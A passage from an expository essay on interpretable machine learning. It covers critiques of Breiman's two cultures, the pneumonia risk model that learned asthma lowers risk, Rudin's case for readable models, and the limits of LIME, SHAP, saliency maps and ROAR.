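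In his reply, Breiman quoted Cox's X-ray passage and wrote "I agree". Where the data address a question only indirectly, he thought it reasonable to build a model from whatever data exist, together with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. He did not accept that algorithmic models were good only for short-term forecasts. Efron had said that most statistical surveys aim to identify causes, and Breiman replied that greater accuracy is a reason to put more trust in the variables that a model "fingers as important". But identifying causes is the same kind of question as Cox's, and Breiman gave no reason why accuracy on similar patients should answer it.

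In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation, argues that both of Breiman's cultures describe data, one with models that people can interpret and the other with models that they can't. He had thought that Breiman was distinguishing descriptions of data from models of the process that generates them, but changed his mind on rereading the paper. In his view, a regression could at least be read causally, while a black box describes "the prediction process chosen by the analyst". Pearl sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened otherwise. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. The hepatitis records are at the lowest level, so they can show who is likely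 to die, but a researcher needs an experiment or some causal assumptions to say whether changing variable 12 would save anyone.

Pearl reads Breiman as telling people who want prediction to give up the illusion of representing nature. That reading is too generous, because Breiman claimed that algorithmic models gave better information about nature's mechanism, and Pearl's criticism applies with more force to that claim. Still, Pearl is happy to leave estimation to a black box once a causal model has established which quantities to estimate and how to remove the bias. He thinks the separation between fitting data and interpreting it has held up over time.

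In an exchange that Pearl published with his essay, the statistician Ying Nian Wu objected that all models are for prediction. A causal model predicts p(y | do(x)), the outcome when somebody sets x, instead of p(y | x), the outcome when somebody observes x. Pearl answered that lumping the two kinds of prediction together hides where the information has to come from. Both points seem right. Wu's notation shows that it is reasonable to judge an explanation by its predictions, as long as they are about interventions and somebody carries those interventions out.

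In *The Two Cultures* (2021), Robert Kass, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon who analyses recordings from the brain, separates two practices that Breiman had blurred together, using an algorithm to analyse data and judging the analysis by prediction. A scientist could adopt the first without the second. Kass says that a held-out test assumes the test data are statistically equivalent to the new data a scientist cares about. He considers this appropriate in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange" in most of science. Scientists come to trust a result when it holds up across different experiments, recording devices and even species. Efron's early and late patients are a small example of what can happen when the equivalence fails.

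Kass also thinks that Breiman set statistical models an impossible standard by expecting them to represent a well-established mechanism. His counterexample is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's study of *The Federalist*, the essays written in support of the US Constitution. They used counts of 165 words to conclude that James Madison, rather than Alexander Hamilton, had written twelve disputed papers. Nobody supposes that Madison chose his words by drawing from a probability distribution, but the result is credible because Mosteller and Wallace tried hard to find flaws in it. They checked whether a few words had too much influence, whether the data contained errors, and whether simpler methods agreed.

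In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, uses Breiman's observation about many good models to dispute his belief that accurate models have to be complicated. If a great many models are about equally accurate, some of them are probably simple. She expects this for noisy problems such as medical prognosis and much less for recognising objects in photographs. She agrees with Breiman that importance scores from an inaccurate model may not reflect the real process. But she would not rely on any single model, even a simple one, to find causes, and recommends causal inference and measures of importance that do not depend on one model. Researchers can now list all the good models of some kinds, such as small decision trees, and check whether a variable matters in every one of them or only in the one they happened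 to fit.

Rudin values readable models for a different reason. Starting in 2007, she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using dispatchers' notes and records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression. The power engineers could comment on the logistic regression because they could read it, and their comments helped her team find problems in the data.

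## A pneumonia risk model that learned asthma lowers risk

In the 1990s a group of doctors and computer scientists, most of them in Pittsburgh, trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They wanted to identify patients who could safely recover at home, which costs far less than a hospital stay. No treatment had depended on the hepatitis variables Breiman found important, which he identified only by number. But in the pneumonia study, a model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, and a doctor who relied on that when deciding treatment could have put patients in danger.

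### The patients and the models

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died in hospital. Medical experts chose 46 variables from the first two days of each stay, including age, blood pressure, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers built eight models from the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights, and a set of if-then rules that a program extracted from the data.

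The test was close to the decision doctors would face. The researchers used each model to pick out the patients most likely to survive, then counted how many of those patients had died. When they used a model to pick about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those picked had died. When they picked between 10% and 60% of the patients, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would typically need hundreds of thousands of cases to tell logistic regression apart from one of the other models.

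In a second dataset, as in the first, the neural network had little or no advantage over the best of the simpler models. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data on 2,287 patients, including some treated at home. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had a bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best neural network reached 0.863, and the rule learner reached 0.851, which was not significantly worse. Logistic regression reached only 0.774, which seemed a bigger gap than in the first dataset. But it had reached 0.829 with half as much training data, so something had probably gone wrong in building the final version, and the researchers suspected their method of selecting variables.

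### Why the neural network never reached patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that a rule learner in earlier studies found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Rich Caruana, the first author, had worked on those studies. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

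People noticed the problem because they could read the rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives examples of rules from the same program, including one that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. A doctor can judge a rule like that and delete it if it is wrong. Reading all the rules would still take patience, since the rule-based models in the 1997 study averaged 204 rules.

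The neural network had learned from the same records, so the team assumed that it had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

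Some of this account rests on memory. Neither the 1997 study nor the paper on the rule learner prints the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. The link between asthma and lower predicted risk is better established, because they found it again when they fitted a new model to data from the same 14,199 patients.

### Right as a prediction, harmful as advice

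Asthma raises the chance of death by making pneumonia more dangerous, but it also lowers that chance by leading doctors to choose intensive care. None of the 46 variables recorded intensive care, so a model fitted to them could only learn the combined effect.

These invented counts show how the combined result can point the wrong way.

| | Died in intensive care | Died in ordinary care | Died overall |
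|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 54 of 900 (6%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| No asthma | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 1,080 of 9,000 (12%) | 1,130 of 10,000 (11.3%) |

Asthma patients die more often than other patients, both with and without intensive care. They die less often overall because 90% of them get intensive care, compared with 10% of the others. A model trained only on asthma status and deaths will correctly predict a lower death rate for asthma patients, and its predictions will stay correct as long as doctors don't change how they treat them.

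If the hospital adopted the model and stopped sending asthma patients to intensive care because their predicted risk was low, their deaths would rise from 84 to 300 per thousand, assuming the 30% death rate applied to all of them. The hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)), the risk if it gave every asthma patient ordinary care, but the model had estimated P(death | asthma), the risk under the care doctors were already giving.

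This differs a little from the usual warning about confounding, because in the invented hospital asthma may really have lowered a patient's chance of dying by getting them better care. But acting on the prediction would remove the care that made it true. As with the coffee diary, a held-out test cannot reveal this problem, and a model that uses the pattern scores better on it.

The table also makes the remedy look easier than it is. Doctors chose which 100 asthma patients would get ordinary care, and they may have chosen the mildest cases. If so, more than 30% of the other 900 would have died without intensive care. The real data held even less information about care outside hospital, since all 14,199 patients had been in hospital. Cooper and colleagues therefore had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, which the asthma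 patients put in doubt. They stated the assumption openly and noted that the ideal experiment, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical.

The second dataset included people treated at home, but the difficulty remained. In the 2005 study, the best network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and only five of them had a bad outcome. Doctors had treated only 280 patients at home, so at least 114 of the 394 must have been treated in hospital. Their good results show how they did with hospital care, not how they would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues concluded that even small gains in predictive performance could bring large benefits. Those benefits depend on patients doing as well under the new policy as under the old one.

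### A model that doctors can edit

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, g converts a probability into a score (the logarithm of the odds), and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and can take any shape that fits the data. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables. The prediction is the sum of these parts, so a doctor can look at one graph at a time and see how many points a patient gains or loses for age, temperature or asthma. If a patient with an average risk of 10% gains one point, the risk rises to about 23%.

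The pneumonia model had 46 graphs for single variables and 10 for pairs of variables. The researchers also trained a much larger model, with 3,956 variables, on data from 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
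| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Like the old rule, the asthma graph showed a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph had a strange shape because the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had entered all normal and missing rates as zero.

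A doctor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. Either change makes the model less likely to recommend sending an asthma patient home. Deleting the graph makes asthma neutral, which still understates the risk if asthma is dangerous. Redrawing it requires a number for how dangerous untreated asthma is, which has to come from medical knowledge because the data do not contain it. Either change would probably worsen the model's score on the test set, because asthma patients in the test set also survived more often.

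The repair is also incomplete because variables overlap. One of the 46 variables counts a patient's other diseases, including asthma, so editing the asthma graph leaves some information about asthma in the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs are based on correlation and that retraining the model with variables added or removed would change some of them.

Doctors can only repair the errors they notice, and they noticed asthma because its effect had the wrong sign. Suppose that another disease triples the odds of death without treatment, and that intensive treatment brings the increase down to 20%. Its graph would slope gently upward and look reasonable, but the model would badly underestimate the danger of sending those patients home. A readable model has an advantage over the neural network because doctors can compare its patterns with what they already know. But even a readable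 model predicts outcomes under past care, not what would happen under different care.

### Does accuracy require opacity?

Caruana and colleagues' intelligible model had the highest AUC of the five models compared on pneumonia and came within 0.001 of the best on readmission. They nonetheless open their paper by saying that machine learning often requires a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility, much as Breiman had said.

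DARPA, which had once made speech researchers prove their progress on shared tests, helped to spread the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Its call for proposals for the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme included a chart that showed more accurate learning methods as less explainable. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, pointed out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She also questioned whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. In her view, the belief sustains itself because researchers who expect a readable model to be less accurate don't try to build one.

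Rudin calls a model *inherently interpretable* when its designers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the subject. One way to do this is to choose the model f that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of f)

where the size might be the number of rules, and λ is the accuracy that a researcher would give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to earn its place. Finding the best model of this kind is hard for a computer, which is one reason people had settled for worse ones.

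Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules using age, sex and past offences was about as accurate. Rudin adds that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, most defendants' forms will contain an error. With 130 entries and independent errors, 73% of forms would contain at least one.

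Rudin also argues against keeping the black box and fitting a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, and if it doesn't, it is sometimes wrong and users may not know when. Even a close match can misrepresent how the first model works. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Inferring from the simple model that COMPAS uses race is the same mistake as treating a proxy for a disease as its cause, except that the mechanism in question is inside the model.

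The argument is strong against a second model offered as a substitute for the whole of the first, but weaker against narrower claims. For example, someone can measure how much a model's errors rise when one variable is shuffled without reproducing the rest of the model. Three readable rules still wouldn't tell a judge whether releasing a defendant makes another arrest more likely, because they are also predictions from past cases.

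### The contest with one readable entry

In 2018 Fair Isaac (FICO), the credit-scoring company where Bruce Hoadley had worked, held a public contest for explainable models of loan default. Google and academics from several universities helped organise it, according to the trade publication insideARM. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, Rudin and Radin (2019) describe the contest's goal as building a complicated black box and explaining it, and say that one team, which included Rudin, "did not follow the rules".

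In the team's own paper, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, the rules sound less strict. FICO wanted explanations of the model as a whole and of single predictions, but the guidelines did not necessarily require a model people could read in full. The team sorted 23 facts about each borrower into ten groups, such as late payments or the age of the accounts. The model estimated the risk of default from each group, then combined the ten estimates with a weighted sum. The researchers also made some effects run in only one direction, as FICO had asked. Averaged over five random splits of the data, the model's accuracy was about the same as that of the black boxes they tried. FICO gave the team a special award.

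The demonstration was good, but the data were favourable. Chen and colleagues say that most algorithms perform almost equally well when every input already has a clear meaning, as these did. One input, ExternalRiskEstimate, also seems to be a risk score calculated elsewhere. If so, a borrower could see how the model used the score but not where it came from.

### Where the dispute stands

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as interpretable. In *ACM Queue* (2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complained that many authors simply declare their models interpretable, though it is unclear what the models have in common. Researchers have applied the word to a list of three rules, a set of 204 rules and a readmission model with more than 4,000 terms. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still calls the trade-off contentious and reports that opponents of the idea think it rarely appears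 in practice, largely because nobody measures interpretability objectively.

In 2025 Rudin gave her fullest argument for doubting the trade-off, which is that when many models are good, some of them are probably simple. The argument applies only when outcomes are noisy enough that complicated models generalise badly, and when simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. She counts additive models and carefully optimised decision trees as simple, along with straight-line equations. She thinks Breiman saw a trade-off partly because the simple models of his day were too crude.

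Recent measurements on tabular data mostly show little or no gap in accuracy between black boxes and readable models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model built from smooth curves called splines. The black box therefore ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every thousand. The researchers conclude that their results are some evidence against Rudin's position, and that an accurate black box with explanations added loses little of what the readable model would have shown. But Caruana and colleagues had found splines less accurate than their own tree-based curves on the pneumonia data, so a different additive model might have narrowed the gap.

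*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network beat the older interpretable models on nearly every dataset tried and usually matched the black boxes, though it fell slightly behind boosted trees and random forests on one. This suggests that the older models did lose accuracy by being readable on those datasets, and that a better design could recover most of it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets and found that methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

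For medical records, credit files and similar tables, the evidence now favours trying a readable model first and requiring anyone who prefers a black box to show what it gains. Rudin proposed a similar rule in 2018: organisations selling black boxes would have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. Her case is much weaker for images and language, where she accepts that complex neural networks dominate. There is usually no equally accurate readable model for these tasks, so someone who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer has to find a way to explain the network itself.

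## LIME and SHAP: an explanation as a second predictor

Rudin had objected to using a second model as a substitute for an entire black box. A more modest approach is to imitate the black box only around one case, such as a single photograph, and use the imitation to explain that one output. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods of this kind, both do *feature attribution*, which means assigning each input, such as a word in an email or a patch of a picture, a share of the credit for a model's output. Both can do this by fitting a small model to predict the large model's outputs, which makes explanation another prediction problem.

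### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) began with a case where held-out testing had failed. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into atheism and Christianity was right on 94% of held-out posts, but it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and had the same pattern. On web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

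LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is meant to expose such problems. To explain how a classifier f labelled a photograph x, the program first divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It makes thousands of copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records what f outputs for every copy. Then it fits a simple model g to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The explanation is the g that achieves

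ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], with L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered photograph, and z′ is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and the original photograph x grows, and σ sets how fast. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice g is a weighted sum of at most K patches, and a user sees the patches with the largest weights. For text, the program removes words instead of greying out patches.

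Ribeiro and colleagues call L a measure of how *unfaithful* the explanation g is to the black box f. It is a squared prediction error, with f's outputs in place of the right answers. LIME has one big advantage over a regression on observational data. It greys out image patches at random, so confounding is not a problem for claims about f.

A low error still does not show which explanation is right. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "wolf" if it detects snow in the left or right patch of a photograph, and 0 otherwise. The photograph has snow in both. Greying out neither, one or both patches gives four copies. With a small σ, the copy with both patches grey gets almost no weight, and with a very large σ, all four copies get equal weight.

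| Left patch | Right patch | Classifier's output | Imitation, small σ | Imitation, large σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| visible | grey | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| grey | visible | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| grey | grey | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The imitation with a small σ gives both patches a weight of zero, and the one with a large σ gives each a weight of 0.5. The first has almost no weighted error, so it scores better on faithfulness, even though it gives no credit to the snow, which is all the classifier uses. It does correctly show that hiding only one patch would not change the output. A user therefore has to know what question the explanation should answer before choosing σ. Random sampling adds more uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) pointed out.

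### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people using a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf, and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

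| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is better evidence than Breiman had for his hepatitis variables, because the experimenters knew what the classifier relied on and could check the students' answers. But the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. It also didn't include a sound classifier, so it did not test whether LIME would make people suspicious of a good one.

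In another test with a known answer, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to readable models that used at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered over 90% of the words that mattered. This doesn't establish that LIME would do as well on a large network, where nobody has a list of the right words for comparison.

### SHAP and the Shapley formula

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed "viewing any explanation of a model's prediction as a model itself". Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of the same form, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where φ₀ is a baseline and φᵢ is the credit for input i. The methods differ in how they calculate the credits. LIME's calculation used weights and a penalty chosen by rule of thumb.

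Lundberg and Lee's alternative, SHAP, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had published a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Imagine that the players join the game one at a time. Each receives the amount by which the payoff rises on joining, averaged over every possible order. For a model with M inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

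The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The payoff v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

In the snow example, whichever patch joins first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a credit of ½. The credits add up to the classifier's output of 1, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. LIME's imitation with a large σ lacked this property, since it gave 1.25 for the original photograph. Lundberg and Lee also required that a missing input get no credit, and that an input's credit never fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

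They also showed that LIME's regression gives exactly the Shapley values if the weight on each copy is

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of inputs present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose them. The formula gives infinite weight to the copies with everything present or everything absent, which forces the credits to add up. An exact calculation needs 2ᴹ copies, over a million for 20 inputs, so the software takes a sample.

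The proof establishes how to divide v, but not which attribution is correct, because a researcher still has to decide what the model's output is when an input is absent.

### The dispute over absent inputs

A model that expects ten inputs will not run on six, so Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known values. This conditional average is hard to compute, so they approximated it by keeping the known values and drawing the others from the whole dataset, as if the inputs were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that v(S) should have been defined by this approximation instead of the conditional average.

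Their example is a model that ignores its second input, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are always equal in the data. In the case to explain, both inputs are 1. The output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the difference to divide between the inputs is ½.

| | Conditional average | Average under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| v(nothing known) | ½ | ½ |
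| v(x₁ known) | 1 | 1 |
| v(x₂ known) | 1 | ½ |
| v(both known) | 1 | 1 |
| Credit for x₁ | ¼ | ½ |
| Credit for x₂ | ¼ | 0 |

The columns differ in the third row. Whenever x₂ = 1 in the data, x₁ = 1 too, so the conditional average is 1. If we instead set x₂ to 1 and draw x₁ from the whole dataset, the average stays at ½. With the conditional average, x₂ adds ½ when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so its credit is ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼. With the interventional average, x₂ adds nothing in either position, so its credit is 0.

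The conditional credits measure how much each value would help someone guess the model's output, and x₂ does help. The interventional credits measure how much the output changes when someone sets an input and lets the others vary as usual. A programmer who wants to know whether the model uses x₂ needs the interventional credits, because the conditional ones give credit to an input the model never uses.

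Janzing and colleagues separate the real features of a person or object from the numbers that somebody types into the program. Nobody needs a theory of how the real features affect each other to work out what the numbers do, because anyone can type in different ones. The effect of setting the inputs in S is simply

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

where Y is the program's output and X_rest are the other inputs, drawn from their usual joint distribution. This is an unusually easy case of identification. Medical researchers can rarely set a patient's history at will, but anyone with access to a model can set its inputs.

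The experiments in the paper add little to this argument. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, took αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the true credit for an input with coefficient αⱼ, and found that interventional averages came closer to it. But for a linear model that formula is the interventional credit, so the comparison was circular.

The conditional version also has an advantage, because it gives the same credits to models that behave identically on the data. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 give identical outputs on every case in the data, so no held-out test could distinguish them. All three have conditional credits of ¼ and ¼. Their interventional credits are ½ and 0 for the first model, 0 and ½ for the second, and ¼ and ¼ for the third. The interventional credits differ because they depend on what each model does with inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Permutation importance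 has the same weakness. Someone who wants to learn about the data would not want the credits to depend on which of the three models the training happened to produce.

Neither version of SHAP supports a claim about the world. In the pneumonia model, an interventional SHAP value would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, which is true of the model but not of the disease. The dispute continues in *cc-Shapley* (2026), subtitled *Measuring Multivariate Feature Importance Needs Causal Context*.

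### Judging pictures by eye

For images, many researchers used saliency maps, which show each pixel's credit as a picture. The simplest map is the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Others modify the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards negative values as it works back through the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that visual appeal had often guided the design of these methods.

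Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, a fixed formula that uses no information about the network, produces pictures very similar to saliency maps that outline an object. So when a network answers "bird" and the map outlines a bird, a person who finds the map convincing may only be recognising the bird.

Their remedy was to test the maps against a null model. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output, and recalculated the map after each change. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot describe what the trained network learned. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from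 those of a network trained on the real labels.

The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Its maps still looked like the bird after several rounds of randomising, but the pattern of positive and negative credits stopped resembling the original almost at once. The object's outline survives because the formula multiplies gradients by the input, so a black background gets no credit whatever the weights are.

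The test can rule out a method but can't show that one is correct, because a map could change with the weights and still be wrong. Whether a method fails also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, highlighted the right object for the trained network and passed the modified test.

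### Remove and retrain

Another way to judge a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the network's accuracy falls. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, by Sara Hooker (not the Hooker who studied permutation importance), Erhan and colleagues (2018), showed a serious flaw in this test. Accuracy can fall mainly because the network has never seen pictures damaged in this way, even when most of the information is still there. A standard network was right on 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new network trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%.

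Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, the researcher deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, then trains a network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A better method should make accuracy fall further. The team compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each condition.

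The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than deleting pixels at random. Averaging the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image, a popular way to make them look cleaner, did not help. Two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps.

ROAR gave researchers an automatic score that anyone could compute, as Wayne had done for speech recognition, and many adopted it. But the score comes from newly trained networks, which can switch to other inputs, as Efron's forests did when he removed genes. In Janzing and colleagues' example, ROAR would therefore rate x₁ as unimportant, although f uses only x₁. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundant inputs cause this problem and suggested deleting pixels in stages, so that accuracy drops once the last copy of the information is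 gone. That would show that x₁ and x₂ matter together, but not which of them the original model uses.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly redundant. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two top-scoring methods tended to delete whole objects while the others deleted scattered pixels, so some of the top two's advantage may come from this bias.

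### Why a correct sum can mislead

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a user can conclude about a model from its attributions alone. They focused mainly on whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether small changes to an input affect the output at all. A rejected loan applicant might ask the first question, and a hospital worried that a model relies on the watermark on an X-ray might ask the second.

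Their theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the credits it assigns add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference data. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's credit depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

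Completeness causes the problem. Suppose a loan model uses only income, and gives one applicant a score of 0.5 and the average applicant 0.7. Because income is the only input, completeness requires its credit to be 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, whether the score rises or falls with income near this applicant. The proof extends this to many inputs. For any behaviour near a case and any value of the credit, some model has both, because its outputs far from the case can be adjusted to produce that credit.

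Bilodeau and colleagues put this as a hypothesis test. Sensitivity is the chance that a user detects a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the chance that the user correctly rules it out when the model does not, each for the least favourable model. For any rule based on complete and linear attributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to detect the behaviour at least 80% of the time when it is present, its guaranteed rate of correctly ruling the behaviour out when it is absent is at most 20%. A user could do as well by ignoring the attributions and answering "yes" at random 80% of the time.

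The theorem describes a worst case, and it assumes a class of models flexible enough to include the worst-case ones. Neural networks are flexible enough, but training might rarely produce such models. So the researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the effects with what the attributions suggested. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the plain gradient and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, although the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input, which puts methods normally used to find regions at a disadvantage. The networks were small and the datasets old, so the exact results may not carry over to current models, but the theorem does not depend on these experiments.

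*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and recommends crediting groups rather than individual inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces such failures to underspecification, meaning that several explanations fit the same inputs and outputs equally well.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide what they want to know and then test the model directly. To find out whether a watermark matters, a user would change the watermark many times and record the outputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. This is slow, but it tests the quantity of interest, so the user does not have to interpret an attribution score.

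### Explanations as descriptive statistics

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that LIME and SHAP are best understood as descriptive statistics, like a mean or a median. Just as an ordinary statistic reduces a dataset to a few numbers, an explanation method reduces a function f, a distribution of data and usually one case x to a few numbers. By this definition, the error rate on new data is also a statistic of a function.

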